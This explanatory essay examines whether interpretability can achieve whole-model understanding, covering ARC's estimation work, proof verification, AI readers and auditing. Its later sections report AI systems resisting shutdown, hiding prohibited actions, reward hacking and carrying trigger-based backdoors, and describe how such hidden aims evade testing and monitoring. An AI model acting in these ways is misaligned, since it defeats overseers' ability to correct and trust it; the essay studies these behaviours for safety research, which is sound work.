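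ARC supported this research, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and treats the research as a starting point for something less strict.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC's alternative is to estimate what a network does instead of proving it. An estimator can treat the 100 leftover errors as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, which makes their expected total about 0.1.

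The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs. If it gives a certain answer half the time, 10,000 runs will typically estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimate can always match the accuracy of sampling, on average, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights.

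ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the estimate must come from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Ordinary sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only from 0 to 0.0001, to account for the 100 tested inputs, unless the explanation showed why the others would also give 1.

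This means that a good estimate can't come from observation alone. It could still come from an explanation that simply contains the right answer, so ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

A structural estimate could be far better than sampling for rare events. In ARC's example, a catastrophe happens only if three one-in-a-million conditions are all met. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

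This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the same kind of prompt triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Someone could understand each condition perfectly and still wrongly assume independence. Winer similarly writes that no single neuron can be deceptive, but that checking neurons one by one would not rule out a deceptive model, because deception depends on how components interact. He wants to divide a model into pieces that are simple and can't "conspire".

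### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's biggest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running the network.

The method tracks statistics through the layers instead of individual inputs. Suppose a neuron receives two independent random inputs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8. The sum has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A standard formula then gives the neuron's average activation after ReLU, about 0.40, without running the network on any inputs.

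The method must also track how neurons vary together. A second neuron with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 has the same average activation as the first, and its sum rises and falls almost in step with the first one's. The difference between the two sums has a variance of 0.08, compared with 2 if the sums were unrelated. A later neuron that subtracts one from the other would behave very differently in the two cases. For more accuracy, Wu and colleagues also track how groups of three or more neurons vary together, using shortcuts to keep the calculation manageable.

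For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computing used, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as much computing. They also proved that the advantage grows in proportion to the width of the layers, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough accuracy. The methods did especially well on rare events. Using roughly as much computing as N test runs, they sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent, whereas N random samples would almost certainly have included no such event.

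This is a case in which having more parts makes the whole easier to predict. The peculiarities of individual neurons in a wide random network largely average out, much as those of molecules do in a gas. But ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular relationships among many neurons much more important, and that the method would then need some kind of advice about which ones to track.

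The methods also do worse as networks get deeper. ARC started a public contest in 2026 to improve them, and its second phase used random networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gave 17 October as the closing date.

Trained networks are hard to understand even when they are tiny. Several of the networks in *AlgZoo* are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

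| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's view of its understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

The researchers divided all possible inputs to the smallest network into six regions, and in each region the network follows a simple formula. By comparing the numbers in each formula, they worked out that the network should make about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to its measured error rate. Estimating the error rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

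ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting to decide whether this counts as full understanding. It counts one bit for each fact in the explanation that has to be checked and could just as easily have been false. The explanation of the smallest network totals about 40 bits. ARC compares this with the number of bits by which training had to narrow down the weights to make the network work, and thinks the two plausibly match. An explanation that takes far more bits than training needed is closer to a list of everything the network does. Checking deeper networks region by region would produce such an explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

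In the 432-weight network, the researchers understand several neurons exactly enough to write down what they compute. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. On the sequence 3, 7, 5, 8, they work like this:

| Number just read | First neuron: largest earlier number | Second neuron: how far the new number exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |

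The values of the two neurons always add up to the largest number so far. Three more neurons use these to compute what the largest number would be if the network ignored one position. The researchers extended the idea to a hand-designed network with 22 neurons, which was right 99 percent of the time.

But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, and they had no good way to handle the errors in their approximations. They can explain how a network could outperform the trained one on this task, but not why the trained one is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that figure from the weights as accurately as sampling can. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described this goal as surprisingly difficult for models of this size.

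This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because the network has so few parts that their number can't be the main problem. It isn't conclusive, because small networks may have to squeeze their computation into a few neurons in ways that larger ones don't, and ARC's standard is stricter than most people need. Someone might be satisfied to know that the network compares running maximums and makes a few mistakes. According to Hilton, methods that use the internals of small language models estimated rare outputs better than simple random sampling did, but not better than the best methods that only run the model.

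In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says it is very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. But he gives less than a 50 percent chance that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 percent.

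Even if both bets succeeded, premise 3 could still be true for human readers. ARC expects that its explanations might be as large as the networks they describe and just as incomprehensible to people. It plans to give them to an algorithm that can use them to estimate what the network will do.

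## Whether understanding must fit in one human mind

Premise 4 is that whoever must understand a model can't keep up as models grow. This is plainly true of one unaided person, but Olah's comparison of a fully decoded network with the Linux kernel doesn't depend on one person understanding all of it. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, and it has about 40 million lines of code. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need almost four years to finish, and by then other programmers would have changed much of it. Nobody holds all of it in mind, yet a good programmer can open any file and, with some effort, work out what the code does. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah thought people could do the same with a decoded network if they were willing to put a lot of energy into it, inspecting every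 neuron if necessary.

### What makes the kernel manageable

Programmers divided the kernel into modules and decided what passes between them. When a program reads a file, for instance, the kernel calls the "read" function of the filesystem that holds the file. Someone writing a new filesystem has to know what that function should return, but doesn't need to know about graphics cards. Most of the 40 million lines are drivers for particular devices, and a programmer who doesn't work on a device can ignore its driver.

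A trained network has only weak counterparts to these aids.

| | Linux kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Comments, manuals and a written reason for most changes | Saved checkpoints, which record how the weights changed but not why |
| Modules | People chose the boundaries and what crosses them | People chose the layers, but training decides which tasks each layer handles |
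| Tests | Expected results for many single functions | Benchmarks for the whole model, but no expected results for single neurons |

The last row reflects a deeper difference. A kernel function has a bug when it doesn't do what its programmer intended. Nobody specified what a neuron should do, so a neuron for Texas that also responds to Georgia isn't malfunctioning. Tests of neuron descriptions can therefore reveal errors in the descriptions but not in the neurons. To make a network as manageable as the kernel, researchers would have to write the documentation themselves, for parts whose boundaries nobody planned.

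A large group has much less of an advantage over one person if the network lacks good boundaries between its modules. Suppose 1,000 specialists each master one module. If a single page describes everything a module sends to the others, each specialist can read the other 999 pages in a few weeks. But if each pair of modules interacts differently, there are 499,500 pairs to understand, and each specialist would have to study 999 of them. So a group can keep understanding a network as it grows only if the network is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, or if someone finds a nearly decomposable description of it.

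Even the kernel's modules can interfere with each other, because nearly all kernel code shares the same memory. A faulty webcam driver can corrupt a filesystem's data. Some faults also survive years of public reading. Dirty COW, a bug that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, was in the kernel from 2007 until 2016. It depended on two operations happening in an unlucky order, and each looked reasonable on its own. Being able to read any part of a system is therefore far from enough to rule out harmful interactions between the parts.

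### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have faced a version of this problem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand patterns. They then used a computer to check that none of these patterns could occur in the smallest counterexample, because checking them by hand would have been far too much work.

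The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read and check all of it. Nobody had done that for the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the machine and its program worked, much as belief in an experimental result rests on the instruments.

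Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he writes only that a proof is too long to include but he has verified it, and the others accept the result because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check whether it is correct, but that an unsurveyable proof can still be a proof.

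The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is now a much more extreme case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

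One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

- The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves exactly that statement, not an altered one.
- Several independent programs accept the proof as valid.

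Only the first of these needs a person who understands the mathematics, and the statement is a few lines long. Software did most of the rest. Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, which answers Tymoczko's worry about reliability better than anyone could in 1979.

Nobody learned from these checks why the hypothesis is true. In their announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. It is still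 a draft and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements that it does not prove.

Within a week, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The argument had never required 17 million lines. Similarly, if researchers ever produce a complete description of a large neural network, its length will be only an upper limit on the length required, and a much shorter description may be possible.

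Sernau's group also posted an edition meant for reading, which Rubinstein says is about 300,000 lines long, four times as long as the compact one. So the shortest version isn't necessarily the easiest to understand.

An account of a network is probably harder to shorten than a proof. Mathematicians can replace a clumsy proof with an elegant one, because any valid argument for the theorem will do. A faithful account of a network has to describe the computation the network performs, however clumsy it is. Lean can also check only claims that someone has stated exactly, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which excludes claims like "this model will never help anyone build a weapon."

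### AI systems as readers

Hubinger called the final fall in Olah's curve "just an artifact of using a human overseer". He instead had in mind an amplified overseer, roughly a person who can hand parts of a question to AI systems and combine their answers. Another model may be able to interpret concepts that are alien to a person, and the AI systems doing the interpreting can improve along with the models they interpret.

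A chess model gives some idea of the difficulty an unaided reader would face. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. The drop matches what Olah predicted for systems beyond human level, but it shows only that these particular concepts were harder to find in the deeper layers. Those layers might still combine familiar ideas in a form the test missed.

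Cammarata wants to use AI agents for what he calls rapid normal science on the network itself, which means looking at neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and testing explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team used agent tools on the old InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. The tools traced the signal through the network and cut connections to see what changed. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera directly and has two symmetrical sides. The car signal picks up this information and flows on to later circuits, some for cars and some for dogs.

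A patient person could have run those experiments on one circuit. The reason to use agents is that they could run them on thousands of circuits, which matters a great deal if most neurons have peculiarities that no general law covers.

Goodfire's *you and your research agent* calls modern networks too vast to understand without powerful tools. It predicts that agents will play a major role and that "scaling laws" will emerge for interpretability, so that developers could predictably get more of it by using more computing power. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this being true.

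Whether AI readers could keep pace depends partly on how much compute they would need. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 100 times as many weights as the smallest and 36 times as many neurons. If every experiment means running the model, each one takes roughly 100 times as much compute, so testing every neuron separately takes about 3,600 times as much. Training also takes more compute, about 100 times as much if both models read the same amount of text and about 10,000 times as much if the amount of text grows in proportion to the weights. A developer who always used the same share of training compute for interpretability might therefore keep up with single neurons. Testing every pair of neurons would take about 130,000 times as much compute, so AI readers, like human readers, would need some way to skip most of the pairs.

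Some tools translate activations directly into words. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained one with a method they called LatentQA. They recorded a model's activations while it read an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, and inserted them into a second copy of the model. They then trained this copy to answer questions about the activations, such as how the first model was going to speak. A user can ask such a tool a question in plain English without first choosing neurons or training a dictionary.

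The answers are hard to interpret, though, because a correct one may add nothing to what the prompt made obvious. The tool might recover from the activations that the prompt mentioned pirates and guess the rest, as anyone who had read the prompt could.

### Relying on a reader you can't fully check

A good summary can leave out what matters most, or describe something other than what the model does. Mathematics has a recent example of the second problem. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two proofs don't correspond, according to Torres's summary of their paper. A computer check of the Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Similarly, an AI reader's account of a network could be clear and plausible but describe a different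 computation from the one the network performs.

People can reduce this risk by asking for claims they can test. If an AI reader reports that a model got to "Austin" through Texas, someone can swap in California and see whether the answer changes. People can also pick claims at random and trace them to the neurons. But random checks of an account, like random tests of a model, will usually miss anything rare.

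The reader might also be untrustworthy. A model that can understand another advanced model is probably advanced enough to need the same scrutiny. If a third model checks the second, someone has to check the third. Using several readers helps less if they miss the same problems, which is likely when they were trained on similar text. If three readers each miss 10 percent of problems and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same problem only once in a thousand cases, but this will happen more often if their errors are correlated.

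People can trust Claude's Lean proof without trusting Claude, because the programs that check the steps are far simpler than Claude. Interpretability has no general checker of this kind, and the closest substitute is an experiment that a person can repeat.

AI readers are easiest to trust when they report a fault. According to Torres, on the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people told Vakil that AI models had helped them find problems. A mathematician can check the step an AI objects to without trusting the AI about the rest of the proof. When an AI reports that a proof or a network has no faults, there is no such step to check. Researchers can estimate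 how reliable those reports are by planting faults on purpose, as auditing experiments do.

Developers could also make a good AI reader unreliable by training a model against it. If they rewarded the model whenever the reader found it transparent, the model might learn only to look transparent. Olah and his coauthors gave a similar warning about using human feedback on a model's internals.

Even if researchers solve all of this and the AI reader is as reliable as Lean, the person who hears its verdict is still in the position of Simon's colleagues, with testimony instead of insight. For many purposes, testimony is enough. Whole-model understanding requires an account that someone can use, and that someone could be a person who asks an AI questions and gets reliable answers. Premise 4 could be false on this view, but it is much more likely to be true if people have to grasp the account themselves.

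Testimony doesn't give people a good starting point for the next problem. Tao (2026) described this danger in September, when the Navier–Stokes problem was still open. He expected a solution to have little direct effect on weather forecasting or other practical uses, so he saw much of its value in what mathematicians would learn along the way. He worried that a mostly AI-generated solution would arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and are a worse one now that machines can produce proofs without it. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. Safety researchers could face the same loss, because if they have only a verdict on this year's model, they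 may not know what to ask about the next one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Olah has used the term "microscope AI" for a model that people look inside to learn what it knows, instead of letting it act. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried something close to this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

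They began by looking for concepts in its activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible sequences of moves, prefers one and rejects others. For each concept, the researchers looked for a direction *v* that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ is the list for a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if two neurons have activations (3, 1) in the preferred sequence and (1, 2) in the worse one, the direction (1, 0), which uses only the first neuron, gives 3 for the preferred sequence and 1 for the worse one. The researchers favoured directions that use few neurons, so that each direction would be more likely to represent a single idea.

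They then discarded most of the candidates. A concept had to be teachable, so they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept and checked whether this student improved on positions it hadn't seen. The way they chose the student removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They removed 27.1 percent of the rest because directions from AlphaZero's own games did not describe them consistently better than directions from human games. Together, the two steps would leave fewer than 20 of 1,000 candidates.

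The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, with no labels or explanations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
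|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues report as statistically significant with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for any results with this average and this split of gains, ties and losses, so the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

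It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up specific concepts, or they may just have started looking for stranger moves. The researchers mention the second possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it. To address a similar problem with the AI student, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less than positions chosen for a concept. No grandmaster got random positions, so the human experiment lacks the comparison that would settle the question. The researchers also selected concepts for being teachable, so success with these 13 concepts is weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's other ideas people could learn.

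One puzzle illustrates how unfamiliar the ideas were. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which justifies the apparently wasted move. In one line, White can then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, though the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

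On this concept, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. Yet Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the puzzle had in common with another one based on the same concept. So people may be able to learn to use a machine's idea before anyone can state it. The grandmasters had more than testimony, because they found the moves themselves, but they lacked an explanation they could write down and pass on.

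Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions, probably soon, that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" in an article summarised by Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He considers it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

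Teaching by example may not solve this problem in physics. According to the article, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with methods they couldn't fully explain to their peers. But Krenn thinks tools, possibly based on AI, could help break such solutions into manageable chunks. Physicists could then study a solution much as programmers study the kernel, provided each chunk makes sense without all the others.

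## Which safety questions need the whole model

The grandmasters used a few of AlphaZero's ideas without knowing how the rest of the network works, and much safety work also requires understanding only part of a model. A company that wants to catch requests for malware needs something inside its model that reliably tracks such requests, and it can leave everything else unexplained. But if the company wants to show that the model has no hidden aim, such an aim could be in any part it leaves unexplained.

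| Question | What an answer needs | How people can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this user asking for malware? | A few parts that track such requests | Try it on examples they have already labelled |
| Why did this agent delete the log? | The causes of one action | Change a suspected cause and run the model again |
| Did later training add a hidden behaviour? | The changes that matter between two versions of the model | Plant such behaviours and see how many they find |
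| Is the model free of hidden aims? | Every part, and every combination of parts that could matter | No direct check exists |

### Detecting and steering what people can name

Shone and Dunlap tested whether ordinary neurons are good enough for the first kind of question. They had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and the words it adds to the output. Nobody had to train a dictionary or label examples.

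The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that has thousands of labelled attacks would therefore probably do better to train a classifier. Neurons look more useful when a new kind of attack appears and nobody has collected examples of it yet.

Researchers can also use neurons to steer a model by adding a neuron's fixed output list to the residual stream. In the network that completed "The dog chased the", adding (0, 2) to the stream would raise the score for "cat" by 2, however active the neuron was. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

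More elaborate tools don't necessarily do better at this. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of steering language models and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports a similar pattern in his team's work. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but steering vectors and probes did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. A probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples.

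According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's 2025 podcast interview with Nanda, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9 percent accuracy, even when jailbreaks had got past the model's refusals. Probes are also cheap enough to run on every request, whereas monitoring with another language model might cost 100 times as much.

Even a very accurate probe can produce many false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe misclassifies about 0.1 percent of both harmful and harmless requests. In a million requests, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. It would still work well as a first filter, because a slower monitor could then check about 1,100 requests instead of a million.

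Probes can detect some kinds of bad behaviour as well as bad requests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time.

These methods work because someone knows what to look for. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models with up to 8 billion weights to try to switch off their backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. A general-purpose direction, built from six questions that Anthropic had published for catching such models, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

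Knowing which subject a neuron responds to may not be enough to judge whether a model is safe. A neuron for biological weapons could be just as active when the model refuses to help make them as when it helps. To tell those cases apart, researchers need to know what the model does with the information.

### Explaining one incident

Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a major security vulnerability in important monitoring code. The model might simply be confused, and he thinks nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. To give that account, researchers would need to trace the causes of one action in one context. The circuit could be far longer than the one for Dallas, because an agent may have read and written thousands of words before it acted. But researchers can ignore any part of the model that wasn't involved, and they can test their account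 by changing a suspected cause and running the model again.

Researchers can sometimes answer a safety question without finding a circuit. To investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, Nanda, Engels and colleagues read the model's written reasoning. It suggested that the model was confused about how to finish the problems and also allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Palisade, the group that had first reported such behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. A good explanation of one model's behaviour may therefore not apply to another model that does the same thing.

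This approach depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents have also become more serious. Lindsey writes that AI systems, including Claude, have used hacking techniques against real targets and tried to hide prohibited actions. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and if the model didn't write that down, they have to look at its activations.

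One newer tool translates activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in plain language, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the activation's information.

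During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although it hadn't said so. The tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked its findings with other methods.

### Searching for a planted aim

Researchers can practise looking for hidden aims by planting one. In an auditing game, a red team secretly trains a flaw into a model, and blue teams try to find it. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

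In the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams found the planted aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. The teams with sparse autoencoders also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts, so Wiblin gives the tool too much credit when he summarizes the result as a win for those teams.

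Nanda, Engels and colleagues think highly of this game but note that the data given to the teams included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, which the red team had used to plant the aim. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. A developer whose model had picked up an aim by accident might have no such documents to find.

The natural language tool has done well on an automated benchmark that partly avoids this problem. AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than those with other tools, and they could succeed without its training data. This is better evidence that looking inside the model helped.

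Auditors can also compare a model before and after the suspicious training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model, meaning one that has had further training, with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on models with three kinds of problem:

- **Backdoors.**
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
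- **Subliminal learning.** A model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. For instance, training on number sequences written by a model that loves cats can make another model love cats.

The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. An auditor with good descriptions of the original model's neurons may therefore be able to use those descriptions to interpret the changes.

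OpenAI has described the limits of a similar method that uses sparse autoencoders. The method picks the features whose activations differ most between the two models, then steers with each one to see which cause the behaviour. Steering with every feature would take too much compute, and the features that differ most may not be the ones that matter. The method also needs two closely related models. If an aim developed during a model's original training, there may be no version of the model without that aim to use for comparison.

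A blue team's success shows that its methods can find an aim of that kind, at least when the team has good reason to look, but not how often they would miss one. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 percent. Even if auditors found 20 planted aims out of 20, they might still miss up to about 14 percent of similar ones.

Aims that nobody planted may be harder to find. Narrow finetuning can leave traces of its subject in a model's activations even on unrelated text, but an aim that formed gradually throughout training might not leave such obvious traces. Auditing games should also include some models with no planted aim, because otherwise an auditor who always finds something suspicious would appear very good.

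### Why finding nothing proves less

One clear example can show that a model has a hidden aim, but to show that it has none, researchers must rule out every place the aim could be. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and their search finds nothing. If the search never raises a false alarm, how far they should lower that estimate depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden aim if there was one.

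| Chance of finding an aim that exists | Chance of a hidden aim after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

In the second row, 100 out of 1,000 such models would have a hidden aim, and the search would miss 10 of them. It would also find nothing in the 900 models without one, so 10 of the 910 models that pass, or 1.1 percent, would have a hidden aim.

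The share of neurons that researchers can explain is the wrong figure for the first column, because the unexplained part of a model may not be a random sample of it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. They think interpretability has succeeded mostly on the legible structure. If they are right, researchers could explain 90 percent of a model's neurons and still have only a 10 percent chance of finding an aim that depends on the rest. If developers remove every aim they find, any that remain will be ones their tools can't detect.

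An aim might also depend on a combination of parts that each look harmless. Hilton imagines three neurons in the model that behaves badly only when it detects that the year is 2032. One checks the president's name, and the other two check other details of the news. A researcher could label all three correctly and see nothing wrong, because the bad behaviour appears only when all three are active. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons to label but about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ possible groups of three. Researchers wouldn't have to test every group if they could work backwards from a dangerous output, but they would need to know which outputs are dangerous and trace every route to them.

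Testing the model from the outside may be even less reliable. Testers could change the dates in news articles to 2032, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising details nobody can predict, such as the president's name, so that at least some versions will be convincing. A good method for estimating rare events might then detect the danger without anyone finding the exact text that triggers it.

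Cryptography provides a harder case. A hash function quickly turns any text into a string of digits, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the digits to a matching text. A model could behave well except when the hash of its prompt begins with 60 binary zeros. This would happen for about one prompt in 10¹⁸, so testers would almost certainly never find one. Researchers who looked inside the model might at least notice that it was calculating a hash.

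Developers already face a smaller version of this problem with unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge. They usually judge success by whether the model stops answering questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism that resembled a backdoor. Examining the neurons helped to show how this worked.

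Nanda told Wiblin that the field should rename itself "knowledge suppression". His example was an earlier attempt to edit a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But the model could also output that Barack Obama was born in Rome if the prompt had mentioned the Eiffel Tower. The edit had suppressed the old fact instead of replacing it. This distinction matters most when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can then try to undo the suppression.

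Understanding a few parts of a model was therefore enough to show that many claims that knowledge had been removed were wrong. Showing that the knowledge is gone would be much harder, because it could remain in a part nobody has examined.

### How much understanding is enough

Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He bet that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

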